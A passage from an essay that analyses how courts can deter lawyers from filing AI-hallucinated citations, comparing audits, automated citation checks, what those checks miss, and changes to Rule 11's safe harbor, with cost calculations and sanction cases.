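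Audits add more when the opponent and judge are less likely to discover fakes themselves. If they already discover half of all fakes, auditing 5 percent of briefs increases d only from 50 to 52.5 percent. If they would discover 10 percent, perhaps because the opponent has no lawyer, the same audit increases d to 14.5 percent. A court could therefore get more from its audits by concentrating on unopposed motions and cases against self-represented litigants. At two hours per brief, auditing 500 briefs would take 1,000 hours of staff time. Some judges may also object that a neutral court should not investigate one side's brief without a complaint.

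Automated checks could cover every brief for much less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project. People can look up single citations on its website, and developers can use it to check all the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flag any it can't find. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes another tool, which takes about eight minutes per document. Its developers tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no error rate.

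If a court ran such a check on every filing, d would be close to 100 percent for nonexistent cases. The court would still need a person to look at the results, because a real decision may be missing from the database or the lawyer may have mistyped its number. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine citations, about a quarter of accurate 30-citation briefs would contain at least one false alarm. Automatically rejecting flagged briefs could make someone miss a deadline.

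Automatic rejection could also make lawyers check less carefully. If the only consequence of a fake citation is an error message and ten minutes of repairs, s is tiny, and it makes sense to leave the checking to the court's software. This would be acceptable if the software caught every kind of error.

### What automated checks miss

Hicks lists four kinds of mistake in AI-assisted legal work, and a citation lookup catches only one, citing a case that does not exist. If the case is real, someone has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Checking whether a later court has overturned a decision requires a citator, a database of how courts have treated earlier cases. Noticing that a brief gives up a good argument requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions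 that courts had set aside.

Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) describes a filing by the patent owner Lexos Media that combined nonexistent quotations, nonexistent and incorrect citations, and misrepresentations. A lookup would have caught the nonexistent citations, and a text search of the decisions could have caught the false quotations, but someone would have had to read the decisions to catch the misrepresentations.

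People can also remove the detectable part of an error and leave the rest. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but kept the false statements of law. A program that compares quotations with their sources would find nothing to compare in the corrected version.

Georgia Tech's tool uses language models to try to assess whether a case supports the argument. Naito objects to using AI to check AI because somebody then has to check the second AI. This objection is weak for a database lookup, which is a simple comparison that anyone can repeat, but stronger for a model's interpretation of a decision. A lawyer who signs on the basis of that interpretation has not read the case.

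Once software removes the fake citations, the AI-drafted brief starts to resemble the complaint from 1987. Suppose that reading the 30 decisions takes 15 minutes each and costs $2,250 in total. If 2 percent of the citations misdescribe a real case, there is a 45 percent chance that the brief contains at least one such error. But the opponent may treat the error as ordinary exaggeration, and the judge may agree. If there is a 10 percent chance that the judge will hold an error against the lawyer, and the lawyer would then lose $5,000, the average loss is about $227. The reading costs the lawyer about ten times as much as it saves, so courts cannot rely on self-interest to ensure that lawyers do it.

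Audits and logs are therefore most useful for this type of error. An auditor could pick three citations from a brief and compare the logged sentences with the brief's claims. This takes minutes and directly tests whether somebody read the cases.

### Should the safe harbor cover fake citations?

Rule 11's safe harbor makes sense for legal arguments. The opponent's letter may point to a precedent or fact that the signer did not know about, and an early withdrawal then saves everyone a dispute. But when the letter points out that a cited case does not exist, the signer could have discovered this before filing, and the opponent has already paid to check the citation.

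In the example of the 30 citations, the safe harbor can reverse the result. Suppose the opponent makes 80 percent of discoveries and always uses the Rule 11 procedure, which lets the lawyer withdraw the brief and rewrite it for $1,000. The average loss after discovery falls from $10,000 to $2,800, and the average loss from not checking falls from $1,300 to $364. That is less than the $600 cost of the check, so the lawyer saves money on average by filing first and waiting for a letter.

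Rule 11's safe harbor gives less protection in practice, because an opponent doesn't have to use the Rule 11 procedure. Avianca's lawyers, for example, told the court that they could not find the cases. Judges have started most of the sanctions proceedings over AI citations, and the safe harbor does not apply when a judge starts the proceeding.

Taking away all credit for corrections, however, could discourage lawyers from reporting their own mistakes. A lawyer who discovers a fake citation the day after filing should report it immediately, but if the penalty is the same either way, the lawyer may stay silent and hope that nobody notices.

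Courts already punish lawyers who fail to correct their errors. NYSBA reports that the lawyer in *LeTennier*, the foreclosure appeal with 23 fake citations, told the judges that 90 percent of the citations were accurate. The lawyer submitted many of the fakes after learning of the problem, and the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for those. Ropes & Gray reports on another case in which lawyers waited until a hearing to admit that they had used ChatGPT and did nothing to correct the citations. The magistrate judge struck the affected filings, ordered new pleadings written without AI, and made two law firms pay $11,747.95 each toward the opponents' costs.

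A rule could encourage lawyers to correct mistakes promptly, without rewarding those who wait for a letter, by making the signer pay for the time others have lost. In the example, checking pays if the average loss after discovery is at least about $4,600. If the lawyer also had to reimburse the opponent for ten hours at $400 an hour, a withdrawal would cost $5,000 instead of $1,000, and checking before filing would again be cheaper. A lawyer who reported the mistake before the opponent had spent those hours would owe little or nothing. Rule 11 does not work this way, because an opponent can recover fees only by filing a motion, and a timely withdrawal prevents that motion.

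A $4,000 bill could ruin a self-represented litigant who did not know that chatbots invent cases. For a first mistake, it may be fairer to strike the filing and allow a corrected one within 14 days, as the Tenth Circuit's Bankruptcy Appellate Panel does. The opponent would then have to pay for finding the error.
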